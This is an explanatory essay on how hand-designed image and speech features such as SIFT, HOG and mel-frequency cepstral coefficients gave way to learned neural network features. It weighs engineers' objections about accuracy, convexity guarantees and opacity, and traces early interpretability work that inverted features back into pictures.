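# Feature engineers' demand for understandable representations and the rise of neural network interpretability

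## What did feature engineers build for images and speech?

In pattern recognition, a feature is a measurable property of an input that a system computes and uses, such as an edge at one place and angle. Until about 2012, the people who built systems to recognise objects in photographs or words in recordings designed most of their features by hand, writing a formula for each, justifying it and programming it. Neural networks have since taken over both fields. A neural network consists of layers of simple arithmetic units joined by connections of different strengths, called weights. Both its weights and its features come from training on examples. Many engineers distrusted learned features. Their complaint, the opacity objection, was that people can neither trust a learned system nor learn anything from it unless someone can explain how it works. Researchers in interpretability, a later field,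 try to explain what trained networks compute, and some of what they have found inside networks closely resembles what the engineers had designed.

The engineers designed features because raw data make a poor basis for comparison. If someone dims the lamp or moves the camera a little, nearly every pixel value in a photograph of a cup changes, though the cup does not. A recognition system therefore had two stages. A fixed feature extractor turned the image or sound into a list of numbers that ought to stay put under such changes, and a classifier, trained on labelled examples, turned the list into a decision. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, in *Can Robots Learn to See?*, called this the traditional "shallow" architecture. In later slides, *Computer Perception With Deep Learning*, he traced it back to the Perceptron, a learning machine of 1960 that computes

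y = sign( W(1)·F(1)(X) + … + W(N)·F(N)(X) + b ).

X is the input, the F(i) are the features, the W(i) are weights and b is a threshold. Training adjusts the weights and the threshold but cannot change the features. According to LeCun, mainstream object recognition between 2006 and 2012 often added a middle stage that grouped features without using labels, but the first stage was still a fixed, hand-designed extractor.

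Hand-designed features had an advantage when data was scarce, because the designer supplied knowledge that a few training pictures did not contain. On Caltech-101, which has 101 object categories, LeCun used 30 training pictures per category and reported a recognition rate of 29.0% for a network that learned its features from the labelled pictures, compared with 64.6% for a system built on hand-designed features. He attributed the gap to the number of parameters the network had to learn from so few examples.

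### Gradient histograms for images

The hand-designed features in that winning system were SIFT, the scale-invariant feature transform. *Distinctive Image Features from Scale-Invariant Keypoints* (Lowe, 2004) presents SIFT as a way to find the same physical spot in two photographs taken from different distances, at different angles and in different light. To choose which spots to describe, SIFT blurs the image by increasing amounts, subtracts each blurred copy from the next, and keeps the points whose value is higher or lower than that of all 26 neighbours in position and blur. The subtraction approximates the Laplacian of a Gaussian, the filter in David Marr's theory of edge detection. The amount of blur at which a point stands out gives its size, so a nearer view of the same spot yields the same description at a larger scale.

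The description itself rests on gradients, the direction and steepness with which brightness changes. Writing L(x, y) for the blurred image, Lowe takes two differences at every pixel. The horizontal one, right neighbour minus left, is dx = L(x+1, y) − L(x−1, y). The vertical one, lower neighbour minus upper, is dy = L(x, y+1) − L(x, y−1). Together they give the magnitude m of the gradient and its angle θ:

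m = √( dx² + dy² )

θ = arctan( dy / dx ).

For example, a 4 by 4 patch of pixels at the corner of a bright square might have the values 10, 10, 10, 10 in its top row and 10, 10, 70, 70 in each of the other three. Only the four inner pixels have neighbours on every side. For three of them, the right neighbour is 60 brighter than the left, and the upper and lower neighbours are equal, so the gradient has a magnitude of 60 at 0 degrees. The fourth, at the tip of the corner, also has a vertical difference of 60, so its gradient has a magnitude of 84.9 at 45 degrees. SIFT sorts such gradients into a histogram with eight directions, 45 degrees apart. Here the magnitudes add up to 180 in the bin for 0 degrees and 84.9 in the bin for 45 degrees, and the other six bins are empty.

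Adding 40 to each pixel brightens the patch but doesn't change the differences between pixels, so the histogram stays the same. Doubling the contrast doubles both entries, but SIFT finally divides the list by its Euclidean length, which leaves 0.905 and 0.426 in either case. The invariance to lighting follows from two lines of algebra, so anyone can check it without running the program on a photograph.

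A full descriptor covers 16 by 16 samples around the keypoint, divided into 4 by 4 cells of 4 by 4 samples each. Each cell has a histogram of eight gradient directions, so the descriptor contains 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 numbers. Samples near the centre count for more, and a sample close to the border between two cells or two directions contributes to both. Before computing the histograms, the method rotates the patch so that its dominant gradient always points the same way, which cancels rotation of the camera. An edge can shift by up to four samples within a cell and still contribute to the same histogram. Lowe took the idea of tolerating small shifts from a model of neurons in the visual cortex by Edelman, Intrator and Poggio. In their experiments with computer-drawn objects rotated by 20 degrees, this tolerance raised recognition from 35% to 94%.

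Lowe chose some of the numbers in the recipe by experiment. He used 4 by 4 cells and eight directions because they matched best in a test on a plane tilted by 50 degrees, against a database of 40,000 keypoints; larger descriptors could do worse. To limit the effect of glare, he also caps every entry of the normalised list at 0.2 and then normalises again. If all 128 entries were equal, each would be 0.088, so the cap changes only entries more than twice that size. He chose the 0.2 limit using pictures of the same objects in different light.

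SIFT finds about 2,000 keypoints in an image of 500 by 500 pixels and describes each with 128 numbers. This replaces 250,000 pixel values with about 256,000 numbers, so SIFT does not compress the image. Its benefit to the engineer is that two photographs of the same scene can yield matching descriptions.

Dalal and Triggs (2005), in *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection*, used nearly the same ingredients to decide whether a picture contains a person. Their feature, HOG, takes differences with the weights −1, 0, 1 horizontally and vertically, which again means right neighbour minus left and lower minus upper. Each pixel in a cell adds its gradient magnitude to the total for one of nine directions. If the nine divide a half-circle, so that dark-to-light and light-to-dark edges count alike, each spans 20 degrees, and the corner patch puts 180 into the first and 84.9 into the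 third. HOG then groups cells into larger blocks and normalises each block, so that a leg in shadow and a leg in sunlight give similar lists. It doesn't search for keypoints or rotate patches upright, because people in street scenes mostly stand and the direction of an edge helps to identify them. A classifier trained on examples then uses the lists to decide whether a person is present.

### From waveform to cepstral coefficients

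Speech engineers started from a waveform, a series of air-pressure readings commonly taken 16,000 times a second, and wanted to extract the sequence of speech sounds from it. A phone is a speech sound as produced. English speakers release the p of "pin" with a puff of air and the p of "spin" without one, so the two are different phones. A phoneme is a class of sounds that distinguishes words in a language. Both p sounds belong to the English phoneme /p/ because swapping them never makes a new word, whereas replacing /p/ with /b/ turns "pin" into "bin". Engineers do not always distinguish the two terms. For example, Zeghidour, Usunier and colleagues (2017) scored their systems on 39 phonemes in a paper titled *Learning Filterbanks from Raw Speech for Phone Recognition*.

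The first stage of a speech system, its front end, turns the waveform into features. With the settings Zeghidour and colleagues give as standard, it cuts the recording into overlapping 25-millisecond windows, one starting every 10 milliseconds. Each window holds 400 readings and is short enough that the mouth and tongue barely move. A Fourier transform splits the window into its frequencies, and squaring the result gives the short-time spectrum, which is the energy at each frequency. A bank of 40 overlapping triangular filters then adds up the energy in 40 frequency bands.

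Where to put the bands is the part that engineers borrowed from the study of hearing. Listeners tell low pitches apart much more finely than high ones, and the mel scale is an attempt to measure pitch in steps that sound equal; according to the course slides *HG4052 · Speech Synthesis & Recognition*, it goes back to Stevens, Volkmann and Newman in 1937. The usual formula, as in Aalto University's *Cepstrum and MFCC*, converts a frequency f in hertz into m mel:

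m = 2595 · log10(1 + f/700).

At 0 Hz the logarithm is zero. At 1,000 Hz it is log10(2.43) = 0.385, which gives almost exactly 1,000 mel. The formula gives 2,702 mel at 7,000 Hz and 2,840 at 8,000 Hz, so the first kilohertz covers about 1,000 mel and the eighth only about 138. Forty filters spaced equally in mel between 64 and 8,000 Hz are about 50 Hz apart at the bottom and about 500 Hz apart at the top. Thirteen of them are centred below 1,000 Hz, which is an eighth of the frequency range.

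The formula is one of several fits to listening data that were in circulation. Ellis, in *Re: Origin of the Mel frequency scale equation?*, traced it to a 1987 textbook by O'Shaughnessy and to Beranek's *Acoustic Measurements* of 1949, where the same curve apparently appears as 1127 · ln(1 + f/700). Davis and Mermelstein (1980), in *Comparison of Parametric Representations for Monosyllabic Word Recognition in Continuously Spoken Sentences*, used a simpler version, linear below 1,000 Hz and logarithmic above, and considered the differences between the published scales unimportant for their purpose. The Bark and ERB scales are alternatives to the mel scale, and Aalto University attributes the preference for mel mostly to tradition.

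After the filterbank comes a logarithm, which brings loud and soft sounds into a comparable range. Many systems stop at this point and use the 40 log-mel energies. Others take one more step, to cepstral coefficients. Davis and Mermelstein, who had 20 filters, computed

c(i) = Σ X(k) · cos( i · (k − ½) · π/20 ), summed over k = 1 to 20,

where X(k) is the log energy in band k. The first coefficient weights the low bands positively and the high bands negatively, and so measures how steeply the spectrum falls. The second compares the two ends with the middle, and later coefficients pick up finer ripples. With only four bands (and 4 in place of 20 in the formula), log energies of 8, 6, 4 and 2 give c(1) = 6.31 and c(2) = 0: a slope and no bulge. If the speaker moves closer to the microphone and every log energy rises by 3, both coefficients stay as they were, because the cosine weights add up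 to zero. SIFT gets the same protection against a change of contrast by dividing by the length of the list.

Engineers had two reasons for using cosines. First, neighbouring bands rise and fall together, and the cosine transform reduces this correlation. The manual of HTK, a toolkit for building speech recognisers, calls the transform virtually mandatory for statistical models that ignore correlations between their inputs. Second, cosines resembled a pattern already found in data. Davis and Mermelstein recount that Pols measured Dutch vowels from three speakers in 17 such bands and computed the directions in which the measurements varied most. Six directions accounted for 91.8% of the variance, and they looked very much like cosines. This hand-designed step therefore imitates something a statistical procedure had already extracted from recordings, which blurs the line between design and learning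 well before neural networks became part of this history.

In a small test, Davis and Mermelstein compared five representations of speech while keeping the recogniser's framework constant. Two men read 57 sentences twice, two months apart, and the experimenters cut out 676 syllables covering 52 short words, many of them easily confused. Ten mel-frequency cepstral coefficients every 6.4 milliseconds did best, with 96.5% of words correct for one speaker and 95.0% for the other. Davis and Mermelstein suggested that these coefficients may better represent what listeners attend to, but warned that the result might not carry over to systems organised differently.

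It carried over for about thirty years. According to LeCun, speech recognisers used mel-frequency cepstral coefficients from the early 1990s to 2011, and the documentation of a later toolkit, Kaldi's *Feature extraction*, still lists the same steps, with 23 bands and 13 coefficients as example settings. But Nadeu, Hernando and Gorricho, in *On the Decorrelation of Filter-Bank Energies in Speech Recognition*, counted "poor physical meaning" among the faults of cepstral coefficients. Each coefficient mixes all the bands, so it doesn't correspond to a place on the frequency axis as a single band's energy does.

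### Gabor filters, Gaussian derivatives and the scale-space argument

Both traditions rely on filters, which are small arrays of weights. A program slides a filter over an image or a sound, and the filter responds where the input matches its pattern. Two families of filters are especially important because researchers later compared them with the insides of trained networks.

A Gabor filter is a sine wave under a Gaussian envelope, the bell-shaped curve of statistics. In one dimension, for sound, Zeghidour and colleagues write it, up to a constant factor, as

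φ(t) = exp(−2πiηt) · exp(−t²/2σ²),

with η for the frequency to which it responds and σ for its duration. (The complex exponential packs a sine and a cosine into one expression.) For images the wave runs across a plane:

g(x, y) = exp( −(u² + γ²v²)/2σ² ) · cos( 2πu/λ + ψ ), with u = x cos θ + y sin θ and v = −x sin θ + y cos θ.

Here θ is the angle of the filter, λ the spacing of its stripes, σ its size, γ its elongation and ψ its phase, which determines whether a bright bar or a light-dark boundary sits at the centre. The filter responds strongly to stripes or edges of one width and angle, and weakly to everything else.

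A Gaussian derivative starts from the two-dimensional Gaussian,

G(x, y) = 1/(2πσ²) · exp( −(x² + y²)/2σ² ),

and takes its slope in some direction. Horizontally this is −(x/σ²) · G(x, y): one positive lobe and one negative lobe, side by side. Applying the filter has the same effect as blurring the image and then measuring its slope. With σ = 1, the one-dimensional version has the weights 0.242, 0 and −0.242 at positions −1, 0 and 1, so that (since convolution reverses the order) it computes a multiple of right neighbour minus left. Lowe's gradient, a pixel difference on a blurred image, is in effect a Gaussian derivative with coarse sampling.

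Gabor filters and Gaussian derivatives overlap. When the stripes of a Gabor filter are wide compared with its envelope, only the middle of the sine wave is visible, and that part is nearly a straight line. The filter is then nearly x times a Gaussian, which has the same shape as the Gaussian's first derivative. Someone looking at a picture of a filter with one light and one dark lobe therefore can't tell which formula describes it.

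Gaussian derivatives were also backed by a proof, unlike SIFT's cell grid and the mel formula. Scale-space theory deals with how a vision system should represent an image at every level of blur when it does not know in advance how large the objects are. Lowe cites Koenderink (1984) and Lindeberg (1994) for the result that, under a variety of reasonable assumptions, the Gaussian is the only possible blurring function.

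One argument for Gaussian blur starts by requiring that blurring be linear and treat every position alike. It must then be a convolution, the same weighted average at each pixel. Two blurs in a row must also equal one larger blur whose amount, t, is the sum of theirs. Convolution multiplies the strength of each spatial frequency ω (the fineness of a stripe pattern) by some factor, and the continuous factors that satisfy this rule have the form exp(−t · h(ω)). If the blurring favours no direction or size, h(ω) must be a constant times |ω|^p. The last requirement is that blurring create no new structure, so a local peak of brightness may not rise and a local valley may not sink as t increases. Only p = 2 meets this requirement, and it gives the Gaussian.

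The last axiom excludes some alternatives that seem harmless, such as averaging every three neighbouring pixels. On fine stripes with brightness values 0, 3, 0, 3, 0, this turns each dark stripe into 2 and each bright stripe into 1, so dark and bright swap places. A Gaussian weakens the stripes without swapping them, because it spreads brightness the way a metal plate spreads heat, where a hot spot can only cool. The family of allowed filters also includes the Gaussian's derivatives, because they measure slopes in the blurred image.

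Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025), in *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, trace this line of work back to Iijima in 1962 and describe it as normative because it deduces the filters from properties that a vision system ought to have. These filters arguably came closer to a principled representation than any other feature of the period. However, the proof justifies them only where its axioms suit the task, and a designer who knows that the camera always hangs upright has little reason to treat all directions alike. The theory also leaves open how much blur to use and what to compute next. Lindeberg and colleagues acknowledge that the necessity argument covered only the first layer of a vision system.

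### Trained weights in place of formulas

A convolutional network keeps the sliding filter and drops the formula for its weights. LeCun gives the computation as, in slightly tidied notation,

A(i, j) = Σ W(k, l) · X(i+k, j+l), summed over k and l, and Z(i, j) = max(0, A(i, j)),

where X is the image, W the filter and Z the resulting map of responses. Put −1, 0, 1 into W and this computes the horizontal differences of HOG before the second step sets negative values to zero. Fill W with values of g(x, y) and it computes the response of a Gabor filter. In a network W usually begins as random numbers. The program runs labelled examples through all the layers, measures the error E of the final answer, and works backwards to find how E would change if each weight changed slightly. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

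new W(k, l) = old W(k, l) − η · ∂E/∂W(k, l),

with η now standing for the size of the step. A weight grows if the pixels it multiplies tend to be bright at the places where a stronger response would have helped. After many thousands of such steps the filter has whatever shape reduced the errors, and that shape is a learned feature.

Each filter uses the same weights at every position, so the network needs relatively few of them. In LeCun's example, ten filters of 10 by 10 weights cover an image of 200 by 200 pixels with only 1,000 weights, although their outputs fill 400,000 units. Later layers apply more filters to the maps that earlier layers produce. LeCun describes a network for handwritten digits that turns an image of 32 by 32 pixels into six maps, shrinks them, combines them into twelve smaller maps, shrinks those, and passes the result through 100 units to ten outputs, one for each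 digit. Training adjusts all the layers together.

The designed systems were already a kind of neural network. LeCun observed that the SIFT pipelines of 2006 to 2012 had much the same structure as his own networks. Both applied a bank of oriented edge filters, then a non-linear step, then a sum over small regions, which is called a histogram in SIFT. For speech, Zeghidour and colleagues rewrote the mel filterbank as network layers, with filters 400 readings long followed by squaring, smoothing and a logarithm. When they initialized the first layer with Gabor filters at the mel frequencies, the network produced nearly the standard features, and training could then adjust the weights.

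The remaining difference was where the numbers came from, and vision researchers could no longer ignore it after a convolutional network won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest. Anyone can print a learned filter's 100 weights as easily as the three weights of HOG's gradient. But the only explanation for why one of those weights is −0.13 is the training pictures and the error measure, whereas Lowe could give a reason for using gradients and at least a record of the test behind the value 0.2. The objection to this opacity is both practical and scientific. Engineers who do not know what a filter responds to, or what later layers do with the response, cannot say under which conditions the system will fail. And if they do not know why a recogniser works, building it has taught them nothing about vision or speech.

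## What did the engineers object to, and did their own features meet the standard?

Computer vision researchers had several reasons for rejecting neural networks before 2012, of which opacity was only one. They wanted accuracy on the kinds of photographs they worked with. Many wanted a mathematical guarantee that training would find good weights. Some also wanted whoever built a system to be able to explain why it worked. A network could meet one of these demands and fail the others, but people who look back on the period often treat them as a single demand.

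### Accuracy

For much of the time before 2012, the complaint about accuracy was fair. *Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018), a history of the quarrel over learning machines, draws on interviews with three anonymous French computer scientists. One of them, a vision researcher, recalled that until 2010 nobody could publish a paper on neural networks, and that only about five laboratories in the world knew how to train them. When LeCun brought a ten-layer network to the researcher's laboratory, the researcher and his colleagues thought it worked no better than the last one. LeCun answered that there was too little data.

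Neural networks had done well outside object recognition. LeCun (2013) lists them in handwriting recognition from the late 1980s and in face detection from 1993, but the first object recognition network he lists that learned entirely from labelled pictures dates from 2012. Hand-designed features had easily won his own test on Caltech-101, which gave vision researchers little reason to switch to networks.

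Jitendra Malik, a vision researcher at Berkeley, was one of the sceptics. In 2017 he recalled in Communications of the ACM that mainstream vision researchers had not believed networks could compete with "our hand designed features and architectures". He had told Geoffrey Hinton, who led the neural network group at the University of Toronto, that to convince the field, networks would have to succeed on the real-world datasets it used. Networks did well on small datasets such as MNIST's handwritten digits, but vision researchers considered these toys.

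The ImageNet contest provided such a test. Programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and got credit for a picture if the right category was among their five best guesses. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, support vector machines, the favoured classifiers of the time, won in 2010 and 2011, with little improvement between the two years. In 2012 Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered a convolutional network, later known as AlexNet. It scored 85%, ten percentage points more than the 2011 winner. Its design differed little from LeCun's networks of the 1990s, but it had 60 million trainable parameters, compared with 60,000 in his 1998 document reader. Fei-Fei Li, who had led the creation of ImageNet, wrote that most of her colleagues had thought of the neural network as "a dusty artifact encased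 in glass".

Krizhevsky presented the result in Florence that October, at a workshop of the European Conference on Computer Vision. Malik was there, and remembers that everyone was impressed but that people argued about how widely the result would apply. They asked whether a network that classified whole images would also help with object detection, where a program has to locate each object, and whether other groups could reproduce the success. They also asked what guaranteed that the training method, which can only find local minima, would find good ones. Within a year or two, Ross Girshick and colleagues had combined the network with an older vision technique that proposes candidate regions, and obtained the best detection results on PASCAL VOC, a standard benchmark. Students and company engineers also learned to train networks reliably.

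Malik does not mention opacity. His article introduces a reprint of the AlexNet paper and praises it as the most influential in the field in five years, so he may have left out objections that still stood. But he says he was a doubter and describes his doubts in some detail, and an experiment or a proof could settle each of them. His account is good evidence that a leading feature engineer could resist neural networks, and then accept them, without asking anyone to explain the weights.

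### Guarantees

Malik's question about local minima had a long history. Cardon and colleagues found one criticism that came up constantly when machine-learning researchers discussed networks, namely that they "aren't convex". The comparison was with the support vector machine. Given a list of features f(i) for each training picture and a label y(i) of +1 or −1, this classifier looks for the weights w and the threshold b that minimise

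½‖w‖² + C · Σ max(0, 1 − y(i)·(w·f(i) + b)), summed over the pictures i.

The sum adds a penalty for every picture on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. The first term keeps the weights small, and C sets the balance between the two. The expression is convex, which means a straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. The graph therefore has no separate valleys, so a program that keeps going downhill must approach the lowest value.

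A network loses this property as soon as it has two layers. Take the smallest case, with one weight v after another weight w, a single training example with input 1, and a desired output of 1. The error is

E = (v·w − 1)².

It is zero at v = w = 1 and at v = w = −1, but it is 1 at the midpoint, v = w = 0, so the line joining the two solutions runs below the graph. The slope at the midpoint is also zero in every direction, so a program that started exactly there would never move.

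In this example the lack of convexity does little harm, because both solutions compute the same output. But a large network might also have valleys of different depths, and nobody could prove that training would avoid the bad ones. According to Cardon and colleagues, defenders replied that with enough data a network has many local minima but also enough redundancy and symmetry to make what it learns robust. LeCun said machine learning had an epidemic of "convexitis". In 2007, when the NIPS conference rejected papers from his circle, they held their own meeting in a Vancouver hotel, where he gave a talk titled "Who Is Afraid of Non-convex Loss Functions?" He argued that if a method works without a theoretical guarantee, the theory is badly suited to the method.

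The guarantee was also narrower than its defenders sometimes made it sound. It covered only finding the best weights for given features, training pictures and penalty formula. The classifier could still be wrong about new photographs, and the features could still be badly chosen. Lowe had chosen SIFT's grid size by trying several, with no theorem to show that he had found the best. Malik wrote in 2017 that there was still no convincing proof that training by small downhill steps is robust, and that he was content to leave the matter to theoreticians while experimenters went ahead.

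Vision researchers cared more about invariance, another kind of guarantee. The vision researcher Cardon and colleagues interviewed remembered someone in Florence asking Krizhevsky whether his models were invariant if the image moved. The researcher said that Krizhevsky did not even understand the question, and that LeCun stood up and answered it for him.

The objection had an answer for movement, and that answer was as easy to check as anything in SIFT. If an image shifts three pixels to the right, a convolutional filter's responses also shift three places to the right, whatever its weights. A later layer that keeps only the strongest response in a region gives the same output as long as that response stays inside the region and no stronger one enters.

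There was no such answer for lighting. Adding 40 to every pixel changes a filter's response by 40 times the sum of its weights. In HOG the weights sum to zero, so the response stays the same. Training doesn't force a learned filter's weights to sum to zero, and if they sum to 0.2, the response rises by 8. Later layers may compensate, and probably do on photographs like those used for training, but one has to test this because the design doesn't guarantee it. The person who asked about moving images wanted something that SIFT offered and AlexNet offered only in part. But the request was for a guarantee about one specific behaviour, and a system can meet that guarantee even if nobody can explain the rest of it.

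### Understanding

The same interview provides the most direct evidence of a demand for understanding. The researcher said that the people who lost in Florence weren't exactly formal logicians, but they believed that "you have to know how to explain why you put the branches like that". They wanted to understand a system's features and reasoning at every step. Then someone arrived with a "big black box" and overturned the field.

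He was speaking in March 2018, more than five years after the event, and telling the story for effect. He said AlexNet had an error rate of 17% and 100 million parameters, while Understanding AI gives 15% and 60 million. He was also describing the beliefs of a whole community, and he doesn't quote anyone who objected in those words on the day. His account shows that one insider thought the demand for explanation had been central. Malik, also an insider, remembered the same occasion as a debate about evidence. Both may be right, since the researchers in the room could have had more than one objection, but the conflict is a reason not to treat opacity as *the* reason for resistance.

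LeCun's complaint of early 2012 is hard to interpret for a similar reason. He had submitted a paper to CVPR, the leading vision conference, on a program that divides a photograph into regions such as sky, road and building. The features came from a convolutional network that processed the picture at several scales, and the program took less than a second on a 320-by-240-pixel image. After poor reviews, LeCun withdrew the paper and sent the conference a letter that soon circulated online. He claimed that the program beat every published method on three standard datasets and ran faster. He wrote that he could not believe the reviewers had counted the lack of hand-designed features against the paper.

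If he described the reviews correctly, accuracy was not what held the paper back. But the letter is an angry author's account, and the reviewers may have had more than one reason to dislike learned features. A reviewer might think that a paper without a designed feature contains no idea about vision, which would be the scientific form of the opacity objection. Or the reviewer might distrust results from a method that few others could get to work, or be following fashion. Fashion certainly had some influence, because it later worked against papers that did not use neural networks. The Gradient's *Limitations of Deep Learning for Vision, and How We Might Fix Them* complains that it has become difficult to publish anything unrelated to neural networks.

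Statements that ask only for understanding are easier to find from the period after neural networks became dominant. On an undated page titled *Deep Learning*, a teacher of computer vision at McGill University describes how colleagues take a network that someone else has trained, adjust it, press a button and write a paper about the score. The teacher says the results are full of "hacks that few care to analyze or really understand". The teacher's own lecture on deep learning shows a black box with a picture on the left and the label "cat" on the right. The teacher accepts that the method performs well on benchmarks but complains that the field has given up science.

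Some admirers felt the same lack. A blogger who had attended CVPR almost every year since 2004 reported from the 2015 conference that networks were crushing the competition, and added, "I just want the F=ma of deep learning." Newton's law summarizes many observations of motion in one short equation, and the blogger hoped for a similar simplification. A French pioneer of deep learning told Cardon and colleagues that the new papers read like programming and did not offer "a description with three equations that make sense for me." Both wanted a theory of the whole method, so an explanation of what one particular filter does would not have satisfied them.

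In *Deep learning structure and innate priors*, an account of a debate with the linguist Christopher Manning, LeCun agreed that deep learning lacks basic principles. But he objected to the idea that engineers should wait for them. When a critic accused machine-learning researchers of practising alchemy, he replied, in a text preserved as *Yann Response*, that inventions have nearly always come before the theory that explains them, as the telescope came before optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. This is a reasonable defence of research without theory, but it is less help to someone who has to decide whether to rely on a particular network before the theory arrives.

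The surviving complaints therefore change over time. Those from before 2012 are mostly about accuracy and convexity, and the demand for understanding becomes most prominent once those two objections are no longer persuasive. That demand was not new, however. Cardon and colleagues point to a 2001 article in which the statistician Leo Breiman observed that new learning methods were becoming both more effective and less intelligible. They count support vector machines among those methods, and most feature engineers used these classifiers with SIFT and HOG.

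### Explaining a designed system's mistakes

Serge Belongie, a vision researcher who was a graduate student in the late 1990s, told RSIP Vision's *ECCV 2020 Daily* (2020) about showing visitors a program that searched for pictures of tigers. It found some tigers and then a pumpkin, and the visitors immediately lost faith in it. When Belongie pointed out that the pumpkin was orange and had little stripe-like marks, they looked at him as if he were crazy.

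His explanation was probably correct, and it was useful. An engineer who knows that a program matches colour and stripes can predict that it will also confuse tigers with other orange, striped things, and can look for a feature that separates them. Critics of opaque systems wanted this kind of understanding. But the explanation gave the visitors good reason to trust the program less, because it confirmed that the program had no concept of a tiger.

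Engineers could trace a mistake to its cause because there were so few steps between the features and the result. Dalal and Triggs's person detector is already much harder to follow. It examines windows of 64 by 128 pixels, each divided into 8 columns and 16 rows of cells measuring 8 by 8 pixels. The cells are grouped into 7 × 15 = 105 overlapping blocks of 2 by 2, and each block contributes four histograms of nine directions, or 36 features. The detector therefore computes 105 × 36 = 3,780 features per window. A linear support vector machine multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and reports a person if the total is high enough.

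Dalal and Triggs wrote the formula for the features, but training chose the 3,780 weights. No single weight corresponds to "horizontal edge at the left shoulder". A cell in the interior of the window belongs to four blocks, each of which normalises it differently, so the same edge enters the total four times with four different weights. To find out what the detector relied on, Dalal and Triggs displayed the trained weights as pictures. They saw that the person's outline mattered most, especially around the head, shoulders and feet, and that the most important blocks lay just outside it, on the background. Nobody had designed the detector to work this way, and they discovered it by inspecting the trained system, as later researchers would do with neural networks.

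A linear classifier at least has one weight for each feature. Many vision systems used a support vector machine with a kernel K, a function that measures how similar two pictures' feature lists are. Its score for a new picture with features f is

score = Σ a(i) · y(i) · K(f(i), f) + b,

where the sum runs over those training pictures that ended up on or near the boundary, and a(i) is the influence that training gave to each. The explanation for a decision is then a long list of resemblances, for example to picture 212 a good deal, to picture 3,407 somewhat less, and so on through hundreds of entries. Training this classifier is a convex problem, and its result can still be as hard to read as a network. Convexity and intelligibility have no necessary connection.

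Recognisers built on SIFT often had a further learned stage in the middle. The program grouped descriptors from many photographs into perhaps a thousand clusters, whose centres were called visual words. It then described a new photograph by counting how often each word occurred, ignoring where. A visual word is an average of many lists of 128 numbers, and it need not match anything that has a name. In a 2012 lecture abstract, *Feature Learning Methods for Computer Vision*, Rob Fergus conceded that SIFT and HOG underpinned many successful systems, but wrote that they captured only low-level edge information. Designers had found it difficult to write features for the intersections of edges or for parts of objects. The formulas therefore helped people understand the first stage of the system, but seldom much beyond it.

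### Turning HOG and SIFT back into pictures

Even for that first stage, a readable formula does not make everything about the feature clear. It specifies how to turn a picture into a list of numbers, but to predict mistakes, an engineer also has to work out which other pictures would give the same list.

Most of the pictures that HOG cannot distinguish are hard to list, but a photograph and its negative are an easy case. Replacing every pixel value X with 255 − X produces the negative. Every difference between neighbouring pixels keeps its size but changes its sign, so a step from dark to light becomes a step from light to dark. The version of HOG used for people counts the two alike, so the photograph and its negative have exactly the same description. Dalal and Triggs intended this, since a person may wear a dark coat in front of a light wall or the reverse.

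Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues (2013), in *HOGgles*, looked for them by running the computation backwards. HOG discards information, so there is no exact way back, and they had to find a plausible picture among the many that fit. Their most successful method uses two dictionaries learned together. The columns of U are fragments of pictures, and the columns of V are the matching pieces of HOG descriptions. For a HOG description y, the program looks for a list a with few large entries that makes

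‖V·a − y‖²

as small as possible, and then displays the picture U·a. In other words, it explains the description as a mixture of known pieces and assembles the corresponding fragments of pictures in the same proportions.

Vondrick and colleagues used the method on a car detector that had confidently reported a car in a patch of water. The mistake looks absurd in the photograph, but the patch does look like a car in the picture reconstructed from HOG. Many other high-scoring false alarms also resembled the target objects in their reconstructions. They concluded that a better classifier or a larger training set would be unlikely to correct such errors, because the features had already made the false alarms look like the real objects.

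They also tested whether people could read the reconstructions by asking online workers which of the 20 PASCAL categories an object belonged to. The workers did better with the reconstructions than with the diagrams engineers normally used, which draw a small star of strokes in each cell to show the directions of its edges. Specialists in computer vision were only slightly better than other people at reading the diagrams. So eight years after HOG was published, even people who knew its formula well had trouble seeing what a given HOG description contained.

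This does not make HOG as opaque as a network. The reconstruction also depends on the dictionary, which comes from natural photographs and fills in missing detail with something likely, so part of the car in the water may come from the dictionary. But however the reconstruction looks, if two patches have nearly the same HOG description, any smooth classifier that uses only the description will treat them nearly alike.

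Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, applied one procedure to hand-designed and learned features. Let φ(x) be the features of a picture x, and φ₀ the features of the original photograph. Starting from random noise, their program changes the pixels step by step to reduce

‖φ(x) − φ₀‖² / ‖φ₀‖² + R(x),

where R(x) is a penalty for extreme pixel values and for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The first term makes the features match, and the second steers the search away from pictures that no camera would produce. To calculate which way to change each pixel, Mahendran and Vedaldi rewrote HOG and SIFT as layers of a convolutional network. This was possible because, as LeCun had noted, they already had much the same structure.

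Both hand-designed features gave back recognisable pictures, and so did a network of the AlexNet type. Its early layers returned something close to the original photograph. Its last layers returned parts of the object in altered positions and sometimes with copies, so that an animal's face might appear in more than one place. The experiment showed what a learned layer keeps and discards without needing a formula written by a person, so the engineers' features had no great advantage on this question. They still had an advantage on others. For example, an engineer can tell without an experiment that HOG ignores the difference between a photograph and its negative, but finding out the same thing about a learned layer usually requires testing it.

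### Speech recognisers with thousands of Gaussians

In speech, engineers had given up readable rules well before deep networks arrived. The French pioneer whom Cardon and colleagues interviewed had worked on speech, handwriting and text, and said that in each field people tried to put knowledge into their systems and data "systematically" displaced it. In LeCun's timeline, speech recognition used statistical models based on Gaussians from the late 1980s and deep networks from 2010. The deep networks therefore replaced a model that was already learned, though its input was hand-designed.

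That model, the Gaussian mixture, estimates how well a short slice of sound fits each of a few thousand states. A state is typically the beginning, middle or end of a phone between particular neighbours, such as the middle of the vowel in "pin". If x is the list of cepstral coefficients for the slice, the fit to state s is

p(x | s) = Σ c(k) · N(x; μ(k), σ²(k)), summed over the Gaussians k of that state.

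Each N is a bell-shaped distribution centered at μ(k), with a width σ(k) for each coefficient, and c(k) is its share of the total. A state needs several of these distributions because men and women, or fast and slow speakers, produce the same phone differently.

A recogniser of realistic size might have 3,000 states with 16 Gaussians each, or 48,000 Gaussians in all. Recognisers commonly took 39 numbers per slice as input (13 cepstral coefficients, plus the speed of change and acceleration of each). Each Gaussian then has 39 means, 39 variances and one share, so the model has 48,000 × 79, or about 3.8 million, parameters. This is far fewer than AlexNet's 60 million, but about 63 times as many as LeCun's 1998 document reader.

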